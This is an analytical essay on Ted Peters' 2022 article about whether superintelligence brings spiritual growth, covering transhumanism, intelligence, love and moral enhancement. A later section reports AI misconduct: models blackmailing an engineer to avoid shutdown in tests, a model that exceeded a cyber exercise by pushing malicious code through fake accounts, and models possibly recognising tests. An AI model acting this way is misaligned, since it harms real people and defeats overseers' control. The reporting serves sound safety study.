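# Ted Peters' "Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?" (Religions, 2022)

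## The article, its author and its question

*Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* is an article by the American Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, published in the open-access journal *Religions* on 26 April 2022. Peters asks whether a technological rise in intelligence, in machines or in people, would make anyone more loving, more faithful or holier, the qualities Christians care about most. He answers that it would not, at least not by itself, because intelligence has no built-in moral compass and the goal of the Christian life is love. The argument is short, but the article runs to thirteen pages and reads rather like a lecture, with jokes, a long railway metaphor and many quotations from other theologians.

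### Peters and the special issue

Peters was born in 1941 and has been a Lutheran pastor for more than 50 years. ISCAST, an Australian association for science and Christian faith, lists him in its profile *Ted Peters* as an emeritus professor in Berkeley, California, where he taught systematic theology and ethics at the Graduate Theological Union and at Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary. He co-edits the journal *Theology and Science*. He has written on genetics, evolution and what extraterrestrial life would mean for Christian belief. He also writes thrillers, one of which has a transhumanist plot.

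Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. In *Ted Peters*, a short self-portrait, Peters (2020) calls himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" with a critical eye. He applauds the hope for a better future and the work toward it, but worries that the human tendency to sin may lead people to use the technology destructively long before any utopia arrives. So he writes the article as someone who wants much of what transhumanists want but doubts that they have understood what stands in the way.

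Peters wrote the article by invitation. Tracy Trothen, an ethicist at Queen's University in Ontario, and Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion at East Carolina University, guest-edited *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health*, a special issue of *Religions* on artificial intelligence and other enhancement technologies. In their call for papers, they noted a lack of published research on how such technologies might affect spiritual health. Every contributor had to address religion or spirituality, and also ethics or spiritual health. The resulting eleven articles cover subjects as varied as the trauma of drone pilots, psychedelic mysticism and the chatbot Replika.

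The invitation left room for answers other than Peters'. The Catholic bioethicist Moira McQueen, whose article in the same issue came out eight days after his, argues that better cognition through AI could be a first step toward moral enhancement for some people, and perhaps toward religious conversion, provided they choose it freely. She grants that better thinking often fails to move people to act. But she considers a change in moral thinking usually a necessary step, and so gives intelligence a larger role than Peters does.

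### The terms

Transhumanists often shorten the name of their movement to H+. The "trans" stands for the transition from today's humans to a successor they call the posthuman, which might be a biological person with a very long life and a much improved brain, or a mind running on a computer. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, Peters (2019) takes all versions of this transition to depend on greater intelligence. Many transhumanists expect a turning point, the Singularity, after which superintelligence directs its own further development and everything else. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted that it will come in about 2045.

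Peters distinguishes two routes to superintelligence. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts the intelligence in a machine, while intelligence amplification (IA) raises a human being's intelligence. His example of IA is a brain chip that gives immediate access to an entire encyclopedia, updated daily by satellite, though he adds that nobody has yet shown that more access to information amounts to more intelligence. The word "superintelligence" in his title covers both routes, so the title could be asking whether a person would become better by becoming more intelligent, whether a machine could have a spiritual life, or whether people would grow spiritually by living alongside such a machine. In the abstract, Peters asks about people who enhance "our intelligence", and his argument fits that first question best.

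Two further terms come from theology. *Agape* is the New Testament's Greek word for self-giving love of God and neighbor. Peters says that it comes to people as divine grace and human compassion, and that they can share in it equally whether or not they are clever. Public theology is theology addressed to society at large. Peters says, with small changes from text to text, that the church conceives it, the academy reflects on it critically, and the wider culture is meant to benefit. In *AI and Public Theology*, a post on his Patheos blog, he writes that a public theologian can offer "discourse clarification and worldview construction" on AI. The 2022 article mostly offers clarification.

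### The future Peters has in view

Peters quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, to show where transhumanists want to go. The passage comes from the last pages of *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom 2008), an essay for the US President's Council on Bioethics. Bostrom imagines a posthuman world, which he calls Plastic World, where technology has reached its logical limits. Its superintelligent inhabitants are "autopotent", meaning they understand and control themselves so completely that they can take on any shape and enter any state of mind. They can remake their surroundings just as easily, for example by clearing a redwood forest and putting up an exact copy somewhere else.

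Peters reads this as the end of a one-way progression toward more intelligence. He accepts that Bostrom's utopia has room for humanistic values such as dignity and freedom, but finds nothing in it that "causally links enhanced intelligence with enhanced spiritual integrity".

That observation is fair, though the quotation makes Bostrom's view look easier to criticize than it is. Peters joins separate parts of the passage without marking the gaps, and he omits Bostrom's remark that in any realistically attainable utopia "all individuals will remain constrained in important ways". These constraints are largely social. However powerful posthumans became, they could not simply arrange to be loved or respected, since that depends on others. The passage is also a thought experiment, not a program, about whether dignity, in the sense of a noble or admirable character, would still have any point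 once technology had removed most hardships. Bostrom thinks it might, if the utopia's inhabitants chose to restrain themselves and to care for subtle values that are easy to trample on, but he says it is difficult to predict whether they would.

So Bostrom does not claim that superintelligence brings goodness with it, and he and Peters agree on the point that matters most to Peters. The passage gives weaker support to Peters' other charge, that Silicon Valley's highest good is intelligence and nothing else. Earlier in the same essay, Bostrom discusses enhancing self-control and compassion, and cites the life of Jesus as an example of great compassion combined with great dignity. Mercer and Trothen, the editors who invited Peters, also define transhumanism more broadly than he does. In AI and Faith's *"New" New Religious Movements*, a summary of their forthcoming book, they list moral and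 spiritual enhancement among transhumanists' hopes, along with physical and cognitive enhancement. Peters has good grounds for saying that transhumanists put intelligence first, but weaker grounds for saying that it is the only thing they want to enhance.

### The argument in outline

The answer to the title's question depends on what "spiritual" means, as Peters says at the start. He defines spirituality as "motivated behavior", and his examples include moral resolve, compassion, faith in God, neighbor love, sanctification and deification. Sanctification is growth in holiness, which Christians attribute to the Holy Spirit. Deification, or *theosis*, is the Eastern Christian teaching that people come to share in God's life and likeness.

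This list mixes psychological and theological items. A psychologist could try to measure compassion before and after some enhancement, and an atheist could care about the result. But nobody can measure deification, and only someone who believes in God will think there is anything there to gain or lose. It is also a little odd to classify sanctification as "motivated behavior" if it is the Spirit's work. The list leaves out things that other writers consider central. Trothen, in an article in the special issue, works with three core spiritual needs: meaning and direction, self-worth and belonging to a community, and loving and being loved. Only the last overlaps much with Peters' list. Someone who thought of spirituality chiefly as a sense of meaning, or as mystical experience, might answer the question differently without disputing any fact that Peters relies on.

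With his definition in place, the argument comes to this:

1. Intelligence, whether natural, amplified or artificial, does not supply moral direction. It can serve good ends or evil ones.
2. Spiritual growth, as Christians understand it, consists in growth in love of God and neighbor.
3. So more intelligence is not in itself spiritual growth.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about love. If growing spiritually simply means growing in love, then a gain in anything else, however welcome, is not yet spiritual growth. The claim about moral direction rules out the reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is good and be drawn to it, so that love would come with intelligence.

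Peters words his answer more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract and the introduction he says "No". When he asks whether enhanced intelligence would enhance compassion, he says "No, not likely". In the conclusion he says "Not automatically", and explains that at any level of intelligence a person must still decide to act morally, show compassion and pursue holiness.

These are different claims, and the argument needs only the last. The two premises imply that someone could become far more intelligent without becoming any more loving, but not that this would usually happen. Learning to read is different from becoming kind, and reading has no moral compass either, yet a population that learns to read might become kinder on average. We would need evidence to find out. "Not likely" is also a forecast about what would usually happen, so it needs evidence about people or machines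 that the premises do not contain, and a flat "No" would need even more.

Peters probably means the modest claim throughout, and this is also the most charitable reading. He limits his opening "No" in the next sentence to the case in which superintelligence is the only measure of human progress. Soon after, he writes that superintelligence would have "no necessary effect" on moral responsibility or spiritual enhancement. The modest claim is easier to defend than the flat one, but it is less of a challenge to transhumanists, since Bostrom for one could accept it as it stands.

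### Five concerns and a train

Peters does not leave the argument as a point of logic. He draws from it five concerns that the public theologian should bring into the debate:

- to contest the view that rationality is the defining feature of humanity, and to give an account of spirituality that does not rest on reason alone;
- to look for a way to invalidate the growing faith in a posthuman future, since technology and intelligence can both serve evil as well as good;
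- to insist that *agape*, and not rational intelligence, tells people how to live a godly life;
- to demonstrate that the transhumanist vision of a posthuman superintelligence is unrealistic and threatens the kind of tragedy that follows a false messiah;
- to be grateful if human wellbeing and the common good of the planet gain from all this research as a byproduct.

The numbered argument directly concerns what Peters says here about rationality and *agape*. The charges of lost realism and false messianism concern transhumanism as a movement and a forecast. They could be wrong without affecting the argument about intelligence and love, since superintelligence could arrive on schedule without making anyone holier.

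Peters wants to contest the idea that reason defines humanity, but there is some tension between this and his statement that Aristotle and the Christian tradition were "on target" in describing human beings as bearers of thought. He tries to resolve it by denying that humans are alone in this. He lists seven marks of intelligence, finds the simplest of them even in microbes, and concludes that it makes no difference to Christian spirituality whether humans are the only creatures at their level.

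Peters gives his practical advice through a railway metaphor, in which transhumanism is a train and the posthuman is its end station. The theologian should board, because Christians too look forward to a transformation of human life and because the technology may do good, especially in health care. But the theologian "dare not ride to the end station", since the Christian idea of a flourishing life depends on love. In a footnote, Peters acknowledges that some colleagues think he rides too far. He quotes the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, who is warier than he is of the slide from enhancement into transhumanism, and replies that one should get on and then get off "when approaching danger". Elsewhere in the article he says to ride as far as conscience will allow, but he offers no test for telling an acceptable brain implant from one that goes too far. By October, in Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022),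 he was describing the public theologian as boarding only tentatively, with one foot still tapping the platform.

### What Peters carried over from 2019

Peters had said much of this before. *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (Peters, 2019) set out a dilemma for philosophers and theologians: either give up the view that rationality defines humanity, or find a way to invalidate faith in the posthuman future. Peters chose to do both, and added three recommendations, about *agape*, the false messiah and gratitude. These five points reappear almost word for word as the five concerns of 2022, although Peters there credits them to *The Ebullient Transhumanist*. The 2022 article makes one small improvement. It calls for an account of spirituality that separates it from "reason alone" rather than from reason, which leaves room for the commandment to love God with the mind as well. *The Ebullient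 Transhumanist* already ranks love above intelligence and warns that greater intelligence could increase the destructive force of evil.

### Two limits of the text

The article contrasts intelligence with love but says much less about wisdom. This is a gap because wisdom might connect the two, since a wise person knows, among other things, what is worth caring about. Peters comes near the subject when he puts sound judgment at the top of his seven marks of intelligence, then says that judgment also needs a moral compass to be morally or spiritually sound. He does not ask whether a growing intelligence might acquire that compass through experience, as people sometimes seem to. Nor does he discuss at any length the possibility that superintelligence would bring wisdom, and that wisdom would bring love.

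Grace, God's unearned favor and help, gets even less direct attention. Peters mentions it when he defines love, and again in a footnote on where transformation begins, but it is not a step in his argument. It had been his main point in *The Ebullient Transhumanist*, where he wrote that the human problem lies in the will and not in the mind, that no amount of artificial or amplified intelligence can transform the will, and that "only divine grace can". In the conclusion of the 2022 article, he writes that "the willful decision to act morally" has to be added to intelligence. Someone who read only the later article could conclude that people become holy by deciding to, which a Lutheran theologian is unlikely to want to teach.

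## Why intelligence does not supply moral direction

Peters' first premise is that intelligence gives no moral direction, and he reaches it after a long discussion of what intelligence is and who has it. In an anonymous review published by *Religions*, one peer reviewer noted that the paper's draft had 11 lines on love and more than 200 in the part on intelligence. Most of the problems in that part come from a claim Peters makes along the way, that AI has no intelligence at all.

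### Seven marks of intelligence

Peters complains that scientists rank creatures as smarter or dumber without saying what intelligence is. He makes an exception for the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they arrived at this definition by looking for features that recur in some seventy older ones. Peters reports one of these features as adapting to the environment "by altering goals". Legg and Hutter actually wrote that an intelligent agent can adapt to different objectives and environments, which means coping with whatever goal it has. The slip matters a little, because a being that revises its goals as it grows cleverer sounds more likely to end up with good ones. They also wanted a definition that would fit "arbitrary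 systems", so a machine counts as intelligent if it performs well.

Peters then gives his own list of seven marks, roughly from simple to complex:

1. Interiority, meaning a boundary such as a membrane, with an inside that maps the outside well enough to guide behavior.
2. Intentionality, or goal-directed behavior that starts from within and can succeed or fail.
3. Communication with the environment, including other organisms.
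4. Adaptation.
5. Reasoning to solve problems.
6. Self-reflection and theory of mind, the grasp that others have minds too.
7. Sound judgment.

Human beings have all seven marks of intelligence, and microbes have the first four. Since Peters counts an organism as intelligent if it shows at least one mark, he concludes that we share intelligence with amoebas. But he says AI is "not intelligent at all". Friends in the industry have told him that it is only a bucket of code. He says that there is no one in the machine to deliberate or decide, and that the mark it lacks is the seventh.

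Peters denies that AI is intelligent because it lacks sound judgment, but this reason does not fit his own rule. An amoeba also lacks sound judgment, and Peters counts it as intelligent. The rule as written requires only one of seven marks, and a program that solves hard problems has at least a fair claim to the fifth. Peters could reply that the rule applies to an "organism" and the fifth mark to "mental activity", and that a computer is neither an organism nor a mind. But those terms would then exclude AI regardless of its judgment, and he would need a further premise about bodies or selves.

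### Wet and dry

One of Peters' premises is that every intelligence we have known so far has been "wet", meaning embodied, while the robots and uploaded minds that transhumanists hope for would be "dry". One reviewer asked why relationship should require a body. Peters responded by adding a reference to 1 Corinthians 15, where Paul says that the resurrected will have spiritual bodies.

A robot has a body, though, so "wet" must mean "alive". That all known intelligence is alive is weak evidence if the observer has already decided not to count machines. Before aircraft, everything that flew under its own power was alive too. The verse from Paul is about what Christians hope for themselves, not what intelligence requires. Christians have usually believed that God and the angels have intellects but no bodies, and Peters himself, a page earlier, describes God as more intelligent than any creature.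 He could still argue that human intelligence is entirely bodily, and that a machine without a living body would not have *our* kind. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that the machine would not be intelligent at all.

### Selfhood as the missing premise

Peters later found a better premise, that intelligence requires a self. In *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence*, Peters (2024) called the pursuit of goals a key mark of intelligence, present even in the simplest organisms, and suggested that it points to a self. He drew on the theologian Paul Tillich's description of the human being as a "completely centered self". In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, Peters (2025) made selfhood essential to intelligence. By a self he means a centered consciousness that views the world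 from its own perspective, sets goals and reasons its way toward them. He therefore calls machine calculation "not yet intelligent", however fast it gets. A machine could become virtuous or spiritual if and only if a self emerged in it, and Peters leaves open whether that could happen.

This excludes present AI, provided that present AI has no self, but it also seems to exclude microbes. Peters repeats the seven marks in 2025 and still says that single-celled organisms show some of them, yet few people would say an amoeba has a centered consciousness. Elsewhere he allows that a self may be "conscious or unconscious" so long as it sets goals and tries to fulfill them. That would include the amoeba, and perhaps also a software agent that breaks a large task into goals of its own. Peters would probably answer that the agent's goals come from its user, since he requires intentionality to be "self-generated".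 But an amoeba did not choose its goals either, since its tendency to look for food came from natural selection. It is hard to define "self" in a way that includes every microbe and excludes every machine without making life part of the definition.

The second reviewer had raised a related problem in 2022. The reviewer argued that Peters' own examples of misused inventions suggest that human beings often lack sound judgment, so an AI that would build more powerful tools without sound judgment sounds much like us, "smart but dangerous". The reviewer then asked whether AI is unintelligent because it is unlike us or dangerous because it is like us. Peters replied that all intelligence known to date is embodied, so the burden is on those who pursue superintelligence to conceive of a non-biological host for it. He also added material distinguishing judgment from sound judgment and defended his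 view that technology is morally ambiguous.

The reply does little to resolve the dilemma, because people worry about what a superintelligent system could do, and declining to call it intelligent does not make it less able to do it. Peters could have said that a thing need not be intelligent, in his demanding sense, to be dangerous. He comes close to this in a 2025 footnote, where he remarks that a superintelligent system would outdo the human mind at calculation and yet might not be intelligent.

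### "No effect exceeds its cause"

Peters also asks whether moderately intelligent humans could produce superintelligent offspring at all. He quotes Thomas Aquinas, "No effect exceeds its cause", and wonders whether this principle might apply to the makers of AI, but he does not press the point. His citation is accurate, but the line comes from an objection in the *Summa Theologica*, which Aquinas states in order to answer it.

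Aquinas discusses giving to the poor in *Whether corporal almsdeeds have a spiritual effect?* The objector argues that bodily gifts have no spiritual effect, because spiritual goods exceed bodily ones and no effect exceeds its cause. Aquinas answers that this is true only of the gift considered as a material thing. A gift made out of love for God and neighbor does have a spiritual effect, and the poor widow with her two coins gained more than richer givers because her love was more fervent. Aquinas does not reject the principle that no effect exceeds its cause, but he denies that it settles the case, because the objector has overlooked the giver's love, which is part of the cause.

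Anyone who wants to use the maxim against AI would have to rule out a similar oversight. The cause of a modern AI system includes vast amounts of human writing and computation as well as its programmers' intelligence, and it is not obvious that any one of these limits the result. Parents sometimes have children more intelligent than themselves. The passage supports Peters' main thesis much better than his doubts about machines, since Aquinas answers that love makes an outward act spiritually fruitful.

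### Forecasts from 2018 and 2019

Peters' verdict on AI rests partly on reports that were already a few years old in 2022. Douglas Heaven wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that changing a few pixels could make a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, mistake a lion for a library. Diana Kwon wrote in *Scientific American* in 2018 that robots with humanlike intelligence were far from reality. Also in 2018, Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, thought it unlikely that computers would match the versatility of the human brain for "many, many years, if ever". Peters quoted Herzfeld's sentence again in 2025, from a newer version of her essay.

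These documents are now historical. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an announcement whose writer reports working with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Willison also observes that leading models released in the second half of 2026 tend to be much better at visual reasoning than their predecessors. Heaven's examples involved images that people had altered to fool a network, so better visual reasoning does not prove that the newer models can't be fooled. The help with mathematical research is harder to dismiss. Although a person contributed to the work, such research depends on telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, which is at least related to judgment.

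None of this shows that the machine has a self. Peters seems to have seen where his case was weakest, since in 2025 he mentions an OpenAI model's score of 87.5 percent on a test of abstract reasoning and asks whether such reasoning defines intelligence. The selfhood criterion does not depend on what machines fail to do, so new results cannot make it outdated in the same way.

### Good or evil

Peters compares intelligence to a teeter-totter because more of it could tip toward good or toward evil. He starts from technology in general, which has given us plows and swords, medicine and poison. The geneticist and theologian Arvin Gouw argues that technologies are neutral by default but human nature is not, which is why people have built atomic bombs and biological weapons. Gouw therefore questions the assumption that technology will make people better, and Peters concludes from this that the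 burden of proof is on the transhumanists. Carmen LaBerge, who writes for a Christian readership, likewise calls technology "morally benign" and places the responsibility on the people who develop and use it.

The second reviewer found the words "neutral" and "benign" a little naive. Peters replied that the naive ones are transhumanists who consider enhanced intelligence an unambiguous good. That may be true, but it does not answer the criticism. Another source Peters cites, the Methodist theologian Alan Weissenbacher, supports the reviewer by warning that what people make tends to reflect their sins even when they mean well. Peters' own word "ambiguous" is better than "neutral", because a tool can be biased toward good or harm from the start and still be used for either.

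A larger difficulty in moving from tools to intelligence is that, unlike a sword, intelligence helps choose its target, or at least informs the choice. The history of tools therefore cannot show by itself that intelligence is equally undirected. To connect the two, Peters quotes Tillich's claim that technical reason "provides means for ends, but offers no guidance in the determination of ends". *Technical* reason works out how to get something, and Tillich's claim leaves room for a fuller kind of reason that also considers what is worth getting. Whether "intelligence" includes the fuller kind is partly a matter of definition, and psychologists have disagreed about it. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Alfred Binet, a founder of intelligence testing, makes judgment the fundamental faculty, while Cyril Burt calls intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

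Peters draws on Tillich's point to warn against confusing the penultimate with the ultimate, or treating a lesser good as the highest one. The theologian Adam Willows lists health, long life, a reliable memory and greater equality among the goods that transhumanism offers. He grants that all of them are important, but none is ultimate. Langdon Gilkey adds that even the most creative human things can become "demonic" when people make them self-sufficient and central. In this tradition, the word describes a finite good that has taken God's place. The reviewer asked whether the ultimate was God, as in Gilkey and Willows, or love, as in Peters' own conclusion, and Peters still does not quite answer this in the published text. He also assumes what he needs to show. He describes what goes wrong when people mistake a means for an end, but more intelligent people might make that mistake less often.

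### Bostrom and the moral realist

The most careful defense of Peters' premise that intelligence does not supply moral direction comes from Bostrom, whom Peters treats as a leader of the transhumanist movement. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is close to Tillich's technical reason. Peters' 2022 article does not mention the thesis, and the only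 work by Bostrom it cites is his 2008 essay.

A moral realist, who believes that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, may object. A reasoner good enough to discover the laws of physics should also discover that counting sand is not worth a single life, and then stop. Bostrom replies that an agent could reason flawlessly about means and ends and still lack whatever other faculty it takes to grasp moral truth. This reply partly avoids the objection, since the realist was asking about a reasoner that lacks nothing. But it shows that the realist must include more in "intelligence" than the ability to get things done.

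In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung grants the realist three assumptions: there are moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. The third is a strong form of moral internalism. Together, they seem to imply that a superintelligence would be moved to act well. The assumptions are respectable. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41 percent toward some form of internalism.

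Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what we should *call* a moral judgment. Someone could write excellent papers on ethics and not care at all about behaving ethically. The internalist does not deny that such people could exist, but says that their "ought" is not sincere. A superintelligence might likewise tell us correctly that killing is wrong and then kill us. The internalist would add only that it had not made a genuine moral judgment, which Dung says is not comforting. An agent can understand what is right without wanting to do it. Peters' 2019 remark about the will makes the same point in Christian terms.

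A milder objection, from the philosopher Peter Railton, holds up better. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may be so entangled that a highly intelligent system would normally learn to do both. Dung points out that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, which is only a claim about what is possible, and replies that a system with moral ability still need not have moral goals. But Dung leaves open whether training for a very wide range of real tasks might put some limits on the goals a system can have.

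Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in humans. This possibility is awkward for Peters, whose argument fits enhanced people best. An enhanced person would start with human attachments and a conscience, and greater intelligence might help her notice whom she was hurting. In a blog post about the paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This suggests that intelligence might improve people's values, but leading scientists also built the atomic bombs on Gouw's list. The human record shows that intelligence can serve evil, but not that greater intelligence would leave people no better on average.

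### Does good conduct come with capability?

Some people seem to expect intelligence to supply moral direction. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett suspect an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as their performance improves. Current systems provide some evidence about whether this is true, but they are far less capable than the machines transhumanists have in mind.

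In earlier tests at Anthropic, models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to such behavior than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this behavior through training. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also gave good ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate just as much, and the improvement carried over better to unfamiliar tests.

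So good conduct had to be trained. Kutasov and colleagues think that where the safety training had gaps, the models fell back on what they had absorbed from human writing, including science fiction about rogue machines, much as Weissenbacher would have predicted. The realist can still take some encouragement, because training with reasons worked better than training with examples alone, which looks like a real connection between understanding and conduct. But the reasons followed a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and the models did not work them out simply by becoming more capable.

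The second case is an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, AISI (2026) recounts, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

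Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This resembles Dung's ethics expert who does not care. But the model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, which one could call a factual mistake that a better reasoner would avoid. The investigators still recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a failure. They found similar results in models from other companies.

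Newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have been able to tell they were being tested. Neither explanation attributes the improvement to greater capability, but the comparison cannot rule that out, because newer models usually differ from older ones in both capability and training.

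The episode is instructive whether or not Mythos 5 is intelligent. By Peters' 2025 criterion, the machine had no self, so strictly speaking no one lied to the maintainer, and the episode shows what a powerful tool can do without a moral compass. By Legg and Hutter's definition, an intelligent agent pursued its goal by bad means. Either way, the capability did not bring restraint, and the bombs and poisons in Peters' other examples were the work of human beings, whose intelligence is not in dispute. His premise would depend on his verdict about AI only if he built morality into the definition of intelligence. He comes close to this in 2025, when he quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that true intelligence is "capable of moral thinking" and notes that this definition includes moral awareness. Even then, a being can be capable of moral thinking without acting on it.

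## Love, grace and whether technology can make people holy

For Peters, love gives people the goal that intelligence does not. He nearly left this half of his argument undeveloped. According to the review history of *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, the second reviewer complained that the draft's section on *agape* had more to do with ice cream, and Peters expanded it. Of the thinkers he draws on in the published article, Knud Ejler Løgstrup and Ronald Cole-Turner do most to explain why love should be the goal.

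### Why love

The Danish Lutheran philosopher and theologian Løgstrup argued in *The Ethical Demand* (1956) that nobody deals with another person without holding something of that person's life in their hands. Anyone who starts a conversation risks a snub, and so has already trusted the listener a little. That trust places a demand on the listener to take care of the speaker, although neither of them chose it. This argument is useful to a public theologian because it makes love of neighbor a response to ordinary life, which means people who aren't Christians have reason to care about it too.

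Intelligence still has a role in Løgstrup's account. He calls the demand silent, meaning that nobody has told the listener what would help, and what the other person asks for may not help. Working out what would takes insight and imagination. A more intelligent person might do this better if she already cared, but she might also be better at finding reasons why the demand did not apply to her.

He also thought that nobody could satisfy the demand just by trying harder. Someone who helps a neighbor because she has noticed a duty to love is doing the second-best thing, since a loving person would have helped without noticing the duty. This fits badly with Peters' conclusion, where he stresses the decision to act morally. The third reviewer raised the related problem that Peters had described neighbor-love as inherent in humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the Christian teaching that everyone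 is sinful. Peters then added a clause acknowledging sin.

Cole-Turner, an American theologian who is fairly friendly to transhumanism, contributes the idea of *kenosis*, Greek for "emptying." It comes from Paul's letter to the Philippians, where Christ empties himself to take the form of a servant. Cole-Turner contrasts this with enhancement, since transhumanists want to add to the self, while Christians hope for a transformation in which the self gives itself away. The contrast is real, but it is about motives. A surgeon who wants steadier hands for her patients' sake is both enhancing herself and giving herself away. The theologian Daphne Hampson has objected that self-emptying is poor advice for people, many of them women, who never had much of a self to assert. Loving one's neighbor probably takes some strength, and technology might supply some of it.

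### Could anyone engineer virtue?

A transhumanist could accept all of this and reply that love has causes too. If some people are kinder than others partly because of their genes or brain chemistry, why not try to increase kindness directly? Bioethicists call this moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change to improve moral motives or conduct.

The philosopher Mark Walker proposed a genetic version, the Genetic Virtue Project, in *Enhancing Genetic Virtue* (2009). He treats virtues as personality traits, meaning enduring patterns of behavior, and cites evidence that such traits have a genetic basis. Researchers could therefore look for genes associated with traits such as honesty or care for others, and people could use the results to have more virtuous children. Walker thinks we have a moral reason to try, since some evil comes from human nature. The project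 could work even if genes only made virtuous behavior more likely.

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that our moral feelings evolved in small groups, while science now lets a few people harm millions. Enhancing intelligence alone could increase this danger, because it would speed up science without improving people's motives. They agree with Peters on that point, but they conclude that we should also look for ways to make people more altruistic and just, by biological means if necessary.

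Lisa Fullam, a Catholic moral theologian, rejects Walker's first step. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, a virtue is a settled disposition to act well for good reasons, acquired by practice, and not just a lasting pattern of behavior. *EudAImonia*, an article in the ISCAST journal, describes Aristotle's view that virtues of character come only through repeated activity and that a single virtuous act does not make a person's character virtuous. On this view, a child born placid is not yet patient, though she may find patience easier to learn. Gayle Woloschak, a biologist who writes from the Orthodox tradition, argues similarly that deification requires a person's free cooperation with God. Gouw is harsher and calls the genetic project "neo-Pelagian", after Pelagius, an early Christian teacher whom the church condemned for holding that people could obey God by their natural powers.

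Another, simpler objection is that the tools do not work. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed the evidence on drugs and brain stimulation in 2017 and concluded that the available techniques had either no morally enhancing effect or a bad one. If they were right, moral bioenhancement was not feasible in the near future. But their finding applies only to the techniques of the time, and a better drug could overturn it without affecting Fullam's or Woloschak's arguments. In a note to *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, Peters adds Michael Sandel's argument that parents should accept children as gifts and not as objects of design. That argument counts against selecting embryos for virtue, but not against adults who want to change themselves.

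Peters' own argument is that technology cannot make people holy because holiness requires a personal commitment and years of living by it. The commitment begins with a choice, by which he means deliberation, decision and action, and nobody else can make that choice for us. Over time, a person who has committed herself to compassion comes to act compassionately without thinking about it. Peters had made this argument a few months before the article in a Living Lutheran column, *My take*, and he repeats it at greater length in Patheos' *Is AI a Shortcut to Virtue?* (2023).

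A machine cannot make my commitment for me, but neither can my parents or my pastor, and nobody concludes from this that a good upbringing contributes nothing to a holy life. Walker needs to show only that technology can contribute to holiness. On Patheos, Peters first says that enhancement by AI or IA "contributes nothing to sanctification", then says that once we have set out on a course of holy living we would welcome any aid a new technology might offer. The two statements are consistent if the aid helps with the works of love and not with the love itself, but he does not say this.

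The Catholic ethicist Brian Patrick Green suggests teaching virtue with virtual reality, which mostly escapes these objections. A simulation could give people repeated practice in situations that call for courage or compassion, and Fullam says a gene cannot provide such practice. The learner would still do the choosing, though the same equipment could also train him to be cruel. The main weakness, which Løgstrup would have noticed, is that nobody in a simulation has really put any part of their life in the learner's hands, so he might become very good at compassion only toward figures he knows he cannot hurt.

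### The straw-man objection

The second reviewer thought that Peters had argued against too weak a claim. The reviewer agreed that technology might increase intelligence without increasing spirituality, but asked, "does anyone really claim otherwise?" The possibility that technology might strengthen some components of spirituality directly is harder to address. The draft dealt only with genetics, which the reviewer considered fairly easy to dismiss, and ignored drugs, brain stimulation and psychedelics.

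Peters replied that discussions of moral bioenhancement were widespread and that he had now placed his treatment of genetic enhancement within them. The reviewer was satisfied, but the revision adds context more than it answers the point, since genetics remains the main case. The objection has some force, since even Bostrom does not claim that intelligence brings goodness. Peters can still say that many people get excited about intelligence without asking what it is for, and that they need reminding. That is reasonable for a public theologian, but it leaves open whether a drug could make someone more loving.

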